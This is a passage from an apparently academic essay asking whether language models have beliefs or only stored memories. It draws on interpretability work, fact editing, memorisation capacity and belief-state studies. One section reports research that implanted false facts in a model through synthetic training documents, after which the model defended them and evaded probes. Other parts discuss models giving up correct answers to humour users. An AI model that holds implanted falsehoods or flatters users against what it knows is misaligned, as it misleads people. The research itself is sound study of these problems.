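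Hofweber and colleagues get from one to the other with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is some claim, and look at the probability that it will answer "yes". Since it could also agree by saying "indeed" or "yeah", they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, which gives as(p). They do the same for all the ways of dissenting, which gives ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

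cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose we ask whether Paris is the capital of France, and the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "yes" and 0.10 to other forms of agreement. It gives 0.08 to "no" and 0.02 to other forms of disagreement. The remaining 0.20 goes to answers that do neither, such as a remark that it is only a language model. Then as(p) = 0.70 and ds(p) = 0.10, so

cr(p) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) = 0.875

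Using the probability of "yes" alone would give 0.60, and adding up all forms of agreement without dividing would give 0.70. Both figures are too low because they treat evasive answers as doubts. In practice, one can count only "yes" and "no", which here gives 0.60/0.68, or about 0.88.

Once we have credences, we can check whether they are coherent. A model with a credence of 0.875 that Paris is the capital of France should have a credence of 0.125 that it isn't. If we ask the negated question and get 0.30, the two add up to 1.175 instead of 1, so at least one of them is wrong as a measure of rational belief. A model that tends to say "yes" to everything would fail this check badly.

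Hofweber and colleagues leave out answers such as "I am quite sure that p" when they measure a model's credence. They want to test whether the model's expressions of confidence match its credence, and the test would be circular if those expressions helped to determine the credence. They also say that the method measures only *revealed* belief and doesn't work for models that lie. We therefore can't use it to find out whether the model that gave up the answer "Paris" had changed its mind or was humouring the user, because asking the question again after the argument would give a lower credence in both cases.

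### What happens inside when the answer changes

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when a prompt contradicts a fact the model otherwise gets right. In one example, the prompt says that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asks what the capital is. The model reasons in writing before it gives a final answer, and the researchers wanted to know whether Paris or New York dominated its activations while it reasoned. They tested Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) and Gemma 3 (27 billion), using only factual questions that the models answered correctly without the false claim.

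To read the activations, the researchers copied them into a separate run of the same model, putting them in place of x in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the model mentioned Paris or New York. They repeated this for many layers and many points in the reasoning. The dominance of an answer is the share of activations from which they could read it. If they could read Paris from 60 per cent and New York from 20 per cent, the difference would be 0.40 in favour of Paris. The table gives the median difference across 300 factual questions for each condition. A positive number means the correct answer was more dominant, and a negative number means the false one was.

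| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, attributed to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

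Asserting the false answer had a much larger effect than merely mentioning it, which made little difference, and a reliable source had more effect than an unreliable one. This is roughly how beliefs should respond to testimony. The two models also differed greatly. When the prompt contradicted the correct answer, that answer usually stayed dominant in Llama, but the false answer usually became dominant in Gemma.

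The researchers then tested whether dominance affects the final answer. They took activations from which they could read the answer the model had not chosen, and added them back in at intervals while the model reasoned. This shifted the final scores as intended in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the change, against 50 per cent by chance. A shift counted as a success even if the final answer stayed the same, so these figures don't measure how often the answer changed.

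They also tested whether models can detect these states in themselves. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the models had to label an answer's dominance as low, medium or high, without being told what the labels meant. On factual questions they were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, Llama did no better than chance. Some ability to monitor such states would help a model correct its beliefs, but these results are fairly weak evidence that models have it.

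Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these states beliefs because they guide behaviour, but their definition is weaker than Herrmann and Levinstein's. They look for a representation of a city, New York, whereas a belief would be that New York *is the capital of France*. The model may represent New York strongly because it takes the claim to be true, or because it is preparing to say what the user wants. The instruction to treat the user as authoritative makes these two explanations especially hard to tell apart, since a model could follow it without believing anything new. The experiment shows that something inside the model responds to the reliability of a source and influences the answer, but it is less clear that this is a belief about France.

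### Representing Anna's belief

A model can represent what someone else believes without believing it. In one story in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), a chef called Mei watches a hailstorm damage her vegetables. The model correctly answered that Mei believed they were damaged, but after the researchers changed its activations, it answered that she believed they were ripe. The model could give either answer about Mei's belief without having its own belief about the vegetables.

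*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) traces how language models keep what a character believes separate from what is true. The researchers gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The researchers searched for a small part of the activations that they could copy from one run to another to change the answer. If Anna believes the cup is blue in one text and red in another, copying the right part from the second run into the first makes the model complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "red".

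The part that carried the colour, which the researchers call the value slot, did not record whose view it was. The slot they found using questions about Anna also controlled the answers to questions about reality, with 89 to 95 per cent of the full effect. A different part, which they call the router, was active at the point where the question comes and determined which colour the model gave. Copying the router from the other text could switch an answer from Anna's colour to the real one without bringing over any colour from that text. They found the same arrangement in three families of models.

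The slot worked in much the same way when the model had to infer the belief, as in texts where Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but did not see someone repaint it red. In base models, the part of the activations that controlled one kind of belief, stated or inferred, also controlled the other with 74 to 97 per cent of its full effect. Changing what the character had seen changed the inferred belief in 99 per cent of cases. The texts were all short and followed a few templates, so it is uncertain how far these results carry over to ordinary conversation.

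Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states are beliefs, and the model need not believe that the cup is either colour. "Blue" is the colour Anna thinks the cup is, and "red" is its actual colour in the text, which a model can use as it would a fact in a novel. So reading "blue" from the value slot with a probe does not show that the model believes the cup is blue.

The experiment about Paris and New York may have the same problem. If the models there store a city in something like the value slot, then reading "New York" from the activations doesn't show whether the model represents it as the truth or as what the user claimed. To tell which, researchers would also need to find whatever acts as the router. This is a conjecture, since Steele and colleagues studied different models and much simpler texts, but it is a reason to measure more than which answer dominates.

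### Dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs. Nearly every theory of belief requires dispositions to act as well as representations, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that language models can't act because they only produce text. They point out that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could communicate only in writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with economic games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had previously played the other role. Newer systems provide stronger evidence. A coding agent breaks a task into steps,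 edits files, runs tests and revises its plan when they fail. It is natural to say that the agent has beliefs about the state of the code, a desire to meet the user's request and an intention to carry out its plan.

They see several complications: the agent's goals come from the user's prompt, each session may begin with no memory of the last, and its behaviour may result from competing influences with no clear order of importance. The first is a bigger problem for desire than for belief. An employee who fixes a bug only because her manager asked still has beliefs about where the bug is. Starting each session without memory doesn't obviously rule out belief either, if the agent acts on what it has found for the rest of the session.

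The objection they take most seriously, which Shanahan and others have also stressed, is that a small change in the prompt can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Then a model that said Paris on Monday and New York on Tuesday would not be contradicting itself. The other reply is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. This second reply is hard to test from behaviour, because almost any inconsistency could count as a lie. Researchers could test it if they could identify the belief independently in the activations and show that it stays the same while the answer changes.

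Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, partly because researchers can inspect a model's internal states as closely as they like, while its behaviour provides less evidence than a person's. But for representationalists, those states must still guide behaviour in a stable way to count as beliefs. If the internal state for Paris guides the model's answer under one prompt but has no influence under a slightly different one, it is doubtful that the state is a belief on either view.

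## Memory and the difference between storing and believing

If a model has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France but acts on it only under some prompts, perhaps we should explain the model by what it has stored rather than what it believes. It is also easier to show that a model has stored something than that it believes it. Whether this proposal works depends on whether a model that only stores a fact behaves differently from one that also believes it.

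### Which parts of a model are memory

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory. Semantic memory is memory for facts, such as the fact that salt is sodium chloride. Episodic memory is memory for events a person has lived through, such as her first university exam, and usually involves picturing them. Working memory briefly holds what she needs for a current task, such as a phone number she is about to dial.

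A model's weights are closest to semantic memory. They let it answer that salt is sodium chloride, usually without any record of which document it learned that from. The context window is closest to working memory, because it lasts only as long as the conversation. It also partly resembles episodic memory, since it records what the user said and in what order.

Many assistants can also write notes to a file and read them in a later conversation. Whether such notes count as memory or only as something to read depends on what remembering requires. *Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) explains an influential answer that the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave in 1966. On their account, a person remembers something only if she observed it, now represents it with reasonable accuracy, and does so because of a state that the original experience left in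 her. In one example, a man named Kent tells a friend about an accident, later loses all memory of it, and can then describe it only because the friend tells the story back to him. Kent doesn't remember the accident, because he fails the last condition.

Martin and Deutscher also considered whether it matters where the information is stored. A student who can't remember some chemical formulae burns them into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the exam. The information never leaves his body, but he remembers only what he put on his palm, not what he read in the book. They then imagined creatures who receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing without it. While connected to the box, the creatures remember as we do, without asking it questions, so Martin and Deutscher count this as memory even though the box is outside the body.

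By this standard, a model's weights are like the box, because the model doesn't consult them before it answers. A file of notes is more like the student's palm, because the model reads the notes as text in its context window and can trust or distrust them as it would anyone else's text.

### Remembering without believing

In Martin and Deutscher's best-known example, someone asks a painter for an imaginary scene, and he paints a detailed farmyard, believing that he is making it up. His parents recognise it as a farm he saw just once, as a child. The house, the people and their clothes match too closely for coincidence. Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is remembering the farm. If so, he has a memory without the corresponding belief, because he doesn't take the scene to be real.

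Hoerl (2014) disputes this interpretation in *Remembering Events*. He thinks the painter remembers what certain things look like but not the event of seeing them, which is why the painter doesn't notice that the picture isn't purely imaginary. On this view, the painter knows how such a farmyard looks. The example separates storing from believing on either interpretation, because information about the farm guides his brush even though he doesn't believe the farm existed.

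Some philosophers define factual memory as retained belief, so that nobody can remember that salt is sodium chloride without believing it. Under that definition, memory could not be a rival to belief, because every factual memory would be a belief. Noordhof treats this as debatable in *Relationism about memory*. Psychologists also study "nonbelieved memories", and In-Mind's *Can you nonbelieve it* cites some of this work. In one of these studies, from 2014, Mazzoni, Clark and Nash found that denying people's true experiences weakened their belief that the events had happened but not their judgement that they remembered them.

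A language model could easily be in the painter's position. If a user asks for an invented village, the model might describe the streets of a real one from its training text, without treating the village as real elsewhere in the conversation. Memory would explain where the streets came from without any need for a belief about the village.

### The case for memory

The strongest case for memory relies on how training changes a network. Many of a network's layers are linear, which means that they multiply their input by a table of weights. The usual training method, gradient descent, nudges those weights after each batch of examples in whatever direction reduces the error. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses the fact that we can write a linear layer trained this way as a function of its training examples. If W₀ is the table before training, the layer's output for a new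 input x is

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ · x)

where xₜ is the input the layer received from training example t, and eₜ is the correction that the example produced. The product xₜ · x is large when the new input resembles the old one. The layer therefore responds to something new by adding up corrections from everything it met in training, and similar examples count for more.

This makes every output look like recall, but only in a sense of memory too broad to explain much. Anyone who defends memory as the best concept still needs to say which information the network has stored and how it retrieves it.

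**Keys and values.** Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) offered an answer in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates between attention heads and feed-forward layers, which process each token's list of numbers separately. The feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of the parameters, the numbers that training sets. Leaving out a constant, such a layer computes

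FF(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the list of numbers for the current token. Each kᵢ is a key, and each vᵢ is the value that goes with it. The layer compares x with every key, which gives each key a score. ReLU turns negative scores into zero, so keys that don't match have no effect. The layer then multiplies each value by its key's score and adds up the results. If the scores for three keys are 2, 0.5 and −1, the output is 2v₁ + 0.5v₂.

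Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by sampling 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model. For each key, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that scored highest and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to text that ended with the word "substitutes", and another to text about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, while those in the upper layers responded more to topics.

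The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed its key's best example up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.0004 per cent for guessing. Some of these pairs do store a pattern together with what tends to come next.

However, a single pair seldom determines the output. Typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 pairs, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of *any* individual value. Even in this account, the model often combines what it retrieves into a prediction that no single stored pair would produce.

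Later work has largely supported the basic picture. Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into recognisable features. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the key-value pairs already in the model are almost as easy to interpret as those features. But an interpretable pair doesn't necessarily represent a fact. It may represent a topic, such as "text about television shows", which can't be true or false.

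**Editing a fact.** Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for facts specifically in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it usually lost the answer. In a further run they kept the noise but restored the original activations at one place in the network. The effect of that place is

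P("Seattle", with noise and the restored activations) − P("Seattle", with noise only)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one middle layer's activations at the last token of the subject (the end of "Needle") recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came through feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers take in a subject and produce its remembered properties.

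They tested the idea by moving the Space Needle to Paris. Their method, ROME, treats the second table of weights in a feed-forward layer, W, as a store that returns a value when multiplied by a key. It has three steps:

1. Find the key k\* for "Space Needle" by averaging the layer's activations over several texts that end with the name.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model say "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is, while changing as little as possible about what else it says the Space Needle is.
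3. Replace W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Multiplying the new table by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the layer now returns "Paris" for "Space Needle". C summarises the keys the layer normally receives, and including it keeps changes to other stored values small. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the target answer 99.8 per cent of the time, up from 22.2 per cent before editing.

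Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that successfully editing a fact at one layer doesn't imply that the model stored it there. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. If an edit works by overwriting a fact in place, it should work best where tracing locates the fact. But the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and the tracing results added only 0.1 per cent. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer they tried except the last. An edit can apparently override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. ROME therefore remains good evidence that a feed-forward layer *can* store a fact, but much weaker evidence about where a model normally stores one.

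**How much fits.** A model that produces a sentence from its training text hasn't necessarily memorised it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of 2¹⁰⁰ in *How much do language models memorize?*. The training text may contain the answer, all 31 digits of it, but a model that can multiply doesn't need to have stored them. To separate the two, they measure how much a trained model helps to compress a piece of text x beyond what general patterns already allow:

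memorised bits = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x. θ is a reference model that captures the general patterns, and θ̂ is the trained model under study. If a sentence takes 100 bits to describe using the reference model, and 30 bits when the trained model is also available, the trained model has memorised 70 bits of it.

Morris and colleagues measured how much small models can memorise by training them on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so any success must be memorisation. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Models trained on real text memorised until they reached their capacity. With still more text, the models memorised less about individual examples and began to learn reusable patterns.

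Other measurements give different limits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, measured using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 using random labels. For adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2 bits per parameter for one model. The 3.6 figure therefore depends on the models and data used. The finding that capacity grows roughly in proportion to size has held up better.

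Even at the highest of these figures, a model could recall few whole documents. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that text. Such a model must rely heavily on general patterns. This rules out a simple version of the memory explanation, in which the model looks up what was in its documents, but it doesn't establish that the model has beliefs, since the patterns could be mostly grammar and style.

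### When a stored fact works in only one direction

The reversal curse is some of the best evidence for explaining language models in terms of memory. Berglund and colleagues, who described it in 2023, found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. For example, a model that learns during training that the mayor of some small town is Ada Quill may name her when asked who the mayor is, but be unable to say who Ada Quill is.

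The concept of belief poorly predicts that a model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other, since anyone who believes that the mayor is Ada Quill also believes that Ada Quill is the mayor. A store of keys and values predicts this well, because if the town is the key and the mayor's name is the value, the name may not work as a key. ROME's edits are also one-way, since they attach "Paris" to "Space Needle" without changing the entry for Paris.

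People have one-way memories too. Someone who has learned French vocabulary by translating it into English may struggle to translate back, but we don't conclude that she has no beliefs about what the words mean. So the reversal curse doesn't show that models lack beliefs. But the direction in which a model learned a fact can be a better guide to which questions it will answer correctly than the fact itself.

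The curse also has limits. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that models could compute the inverse of a simple function after training only in the forward direction. For instance, a model trained on many examples of x and x + 14 could work back from the result to the input. The paper suggests two reasons why the curse might not apply. The functions were simple, unlike arbitrary links between new names, and the models already knew from pretraining how to invert functions. On this account, a model can reverse what it has learned if it has a rule to reason with, rather than only an arbitrary link.

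### Facts that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model can learn a fact that none of its training documents contains. They trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with code names like "City 50337", which stood for Paris. One example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the coded one, so that no single distance would reveal its identity, and added noise so that the model couldn't match the distances to ones it had memorised in pretraining.

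They trained ten copies of the model, each on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. None of the examples named the hidden cities. When asked to name the city, the models were right 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also use what they had learned. When asked which food people commonly eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the correct one a probability of 57 per cent. To check that the models weren't just biased towards Paris, the researchers compared each answer with how often the models gave it for the *other* hidden cities, and the results were well above that baseline.

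In another task, models were trained on the results of individual coin flips and had to judge how biased each coin was. A single flip doesn't reveal the bias, so a model has to combine many of them. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models' stated answers were often wrong, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin consistently gave more probability to 80 per cent. This was enough to identify the coin for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4.

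These results favour belief, because a model that takes City 50337 to be Paris can also say what people eat there, whereas the documents alone would give it only a list of distances. The ability was unreliable, however. Models asked to combine functions they had learned separately beat the baseline by only 6 per cent in one test and 20 per cent in another. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, but both models are now old, and the researchers chose the tasks to bring out the ability.

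### False facts that models defend

If storing were all that mattered, how a model came to store a claim shouldn't make much difference. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The others ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

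They used three methods. The simplest was to state the claim in the instructions that precede a conversation, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second was AlphaEdit, which is newer than ROME and also edits selected weights directly. The third, which they call synthetic document finetuning, was to generate articles, textbooks and other documents in which the claim is true, then train the model on 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

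The researchers then tested whether the model applied each claim in related tasks. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also tested whether the model would still hold to the claim when challenged. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

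The methods produced very different results:

| How the claim got into the model | Used in related tasks? | Survives a challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions before the conversation | Yes, mostly | Often not |
| Direct edits to the weights | Rarely | No |
| Training on synthetic documents | Yes, mostly | Yes, unless the claim is absurd |

Models trained on documents sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the invented background. In a separate test with Qwen3, a model trained to reason before it answers, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference to how often it endorsed the false claims.

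In all three cases, the researchers had put the claim into the model's weights or context window. The cases differ in what the model does with the claim, as a belief explanation predicts. The prompted model comes closest to storing a claim without believing it. It writes oven software for 450°F but often abandons the figure when challenged. Direct editing also looks less impressive than it did in 2022, because an edit can change the answer to one question while leaving the model's other answers about cakes mostly unchanged.

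The researchers trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. The probes tended to classify all but the most absurd claims as true, whether the model had learned them from documents or been given them in a prompt. If we relied on such a probe, we would say that the prompted model believed the claim, although its behaviour under pressure suggests otherwise. Perhaps the probe detects what is true *according to the conversation*, just as the colour that a model stores for Anna's cup may be only what Anna thinks.

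A stricter test used probes trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, in a smaller Llama model with 20 of each implanted together. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all the document-trained ones about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that the probe flags as false. The probe may have detected, for example, that their synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages.

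### Acting on what is still hidden

In a game-playing experiment by Kumar and colleagues, agents did better with probabilities for unseen objects than with a record of what they had seen. The experiment separates storing from believing only in an added module, not in the language model's own states. The model has to consult the module to find out where the egg might be, like the student feeling the marks on his palm.

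In their larger set of experiments, Kumar and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much stronger than the two small models in the comparison with memory. Sonnet completed most tasks in two of the games without help, and the module made it only slightly faster. In a third game, where the player sees just part of a grid, the module helped a lot. The researchers suggest that on easier tasks a large enough model may track the hidden situation by itself. If so, the small gain is weak evidence that such models form their own estimates of what they can't see. But a model could also succeed by searching sensible places in a sensible order, and the researchers didn't look inside Sonnet for anything resembling a probability.

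### Is inference just recall plus computation?

Those who favor memory as the explanation can accept all these results and reply that inference is recall plus computation. When someone asks about City 50337, the model recalls the distances it saw and works out that the city must be Paris. It then recalls what people eat in France. On this view, everything the model draws on is stored, so the explanation doesn't need a separate state of belief.

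Treutlein and colleagues have some evidence against this version of the reply. They put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions, without letting it reason in writing. It essentially failed to identify the cities, and going from 10 examples to 200 made little or no difference. If the model can't work out the answer from distances in its prompt, it probably can't do so from distances it has to recall, so it more likely worked out the answer during training. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since training used about 5,000 examples for each city and the researchers made no special effort to improve the prompted version. GPT-4 also did better with examples in its prompt in preliminary tests.

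A defender of the memory explanation can reply that the model worked out "City 50337 is Paris" while training on the distances, stored it, and now recalls it. This is a reasonable description, but it means we could no longer predict what the model has stored by looking up what is written in the documents. We would have to ask what the documents *support*, which is how we would predict the beliefs of a sensible reader.

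The reply works better for implanted facts. Perhaps a model goes with whichever claim it has stored more strongly. Tens of thousands of documents about baking cakes in hot ovens could outweigh ordinary recipes, but not everything the model has learned about gravity. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models resolve conflicts in their training data partly by how often a claim appears. They also found that a model trained on the false law of gravity would use it to solve physics problems, but would identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A single belief about gravity should lead the model to treat the law the same way both times. The inconsistency is easy to explain if different questions retrieve different stored items.

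The defender must use "computation" to explain why a model that has the cake temperature in its instructions gives it up when challenged, while a model that learned it from documents designs ovens around it and argues for it. The defender could specify, for each stored item, whether the model uses it as a premise in reasoning, acts on it in unrelated tasks and gives it up when evidence counts against it. This larger account could predict the behaviour well, but the additions describe belief in the functional sense.

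A defender of the memory view can still make a claim about mechanism, that beliefs in a language model consist of stored information and the processes that use it. These experiments don't count against that claim, and someone who explains models in terms of belief can accept it. Memory is also still the better concept for explaining retrieval, such as why a model can name the mayor but can't say who Ada Quill is.

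Storage and belief can lead to more sharply different predictions about the effect of a claim's source. Researchers could train one copy of a model on 40,000 documents that present a claim as the work of careful experts, and another on 40,000 that attribute it to a known hoaxer. If only strength of storage matters, the two copies should rely on the claim about equally. Slocum and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which models favoured sources that appeared trustworthy, which suggests that the first copy would rely on the claim more.

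## Belief as a running estimate of what is hidden

When Kumar and colleagues had language models search a house for an egg, a separate program tracked the probability of each hiding place. On theoretical grounds, we might expect a language model to track similar probabilities itself. Text has causes that a reader can't observe, such as who wrote it and what had just happened to them, and predicting text well requires taking those causes into account. In the theory of prediction, a predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden causes of a sequence, given what it has seen so far. If every good predictor needs a belief state, language models seem to need one too.

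### The argument from prediction

Suppose one of two sources is producing a string of letters, and we can see the letters but not the source. Source A produces x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.2. Source B produces x with probability 0.4 and y with probability 0.6. Each source is equally likely at the start, and the source never changes. Bayes's rule gives the probability of A after each new letter:

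new P(A) = P(A) · P(letter | A) / [P(A) · P(letter | A) + P(B) · P(letter | B)]

The table applies the rule, one letter at a time, to the texts "x x y" and "y x x".

| Text so far | P(A) before the last letter | Calculation | P(A) after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.8 / (0.50 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.4) | 0.67 |
| x x | 0.67 | 0.67 × 0.8 / (0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.4) | 0.80 |
| x x y | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.2 / (0.80 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.6) | 0.57 |
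| y | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.2 / (0.50 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.6) | 0.25 |
| y x | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4) | 0.40 |
| y x x | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.8 / (0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.4) | 0.57 |

Both texts leave A at 0.57, so the probability that the next letter is x is also the same for both:

0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.4 = 0.63

A record of the letters distinguishes the two texts, but the belief state is the same for both. Treating them alike doesn't make predictions worse, because any given continuation is as probable after one text as after the other. More generally, what comes next depends on the source, but the predictor has only the past to go on. The best it can do is weight the predictions for each possible source by how probable the past makes that source. It therefore needs only what the past reveals about the source.

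Most interesting sources also change as they go. A hidden Markov model is a source with several hidden states, where the current state fixes the chances of each letter and of each next state. If bᵢ is the probability of state i, and Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that a source in state i produces x and moves to state j, then after an x the new probability of state j is

b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) / Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢ Tᵢₖ(x)

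In the two-source example, 0.57 for A always goes with 0.63 for x, so the example doesn't rule out a predictor that keeps track only of the next letter. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source for which different beliefs about the hidden state can give the same forecast for the next digit. The source repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and we don't know where in the cycle we started. After "01", a random digit must come next. After "10", the random digit is equally likely to have been the 1 or the 0. In both cases, the next digit has a 50 per cent chance of being 0. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 after "01", and has a 75 per cent chance of being 1 after "10". A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next digit would therefore do worse one step later.

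The argument applies most directly to recurrent networks, which carry a fixed list of numbers from one token to the next and lose any information they leave out of it. A transformer language model can look back at its whole context window, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. According to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), training on the next token doesn't guarantee that a transformer's final activations form a belief state. The model could instead keep the whole record and recalculate 0.63 each time, and only experiments can show whether it does.

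### Small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained tiny transformers, with four layers and 64 numbers per token, on sequences from artificial sources with three to five hidden states. The training data included only the sequences, not the hidden states. The researchers calculated the correct belief state for each sequence and looked for a linear map from the activations to that belief state.

With three hidden states, we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. The correct points for one source form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The points from the activations formed nearly the same pattern, which emerged gradually over training. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not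 just an artifact of the linear map.

Another source produces two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between these states in the model's activations matched distances between the correct belief states with an R² (the share of variation a fit accounts for) of 0.95, but matched distances between next-digit forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The activations therefore preserved distinctions that weren't yet needed for prediction, although the researchers could recover them only by combining activations from all the model's layers.

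Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the model used these states to update its predictions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* reports that small transformers carry out a partial version of Bayesian updating that works on many tokens in parallel instead of one after another. But optimal prediction doesn't require a linear representation of belief states, because a hand-built network predicts the three-digit source perfectly without one.

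Real text also has far more hidden causes than these sources, and a full belief state would need more numbers than the model has room for. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests solving this by keeping a separate estimate for each cause. Ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 possible combinations, but ten separate estimates need only ten numbers. No information is lost if the causes are independent of each other given the text. In ordinary prose they often won't be, so a model that keeps separate estimates would have only an approximate belief state.

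### Sources that appear only in the prompt

The small transformers learned about their sources in training. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested whether an existing language model can form an estimate from its prompt alone. They gave the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 a list of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, for instance one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 100. After about 100 numbers, Llama's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true curve. A hundred numbers are too few to show the curve's shape, so Llama seems to have already had a tendency to predict a bell shape, which a bare record of the numbers wouldn't contain.

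They then switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of Llama's predictions soon followed, while their spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. The researchers compared this with an ideal observer who applies Bayes's rule but assumes that the source never changes. After 300 numbers from the new source, that observer would still expect a mean of about

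(1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 = 392

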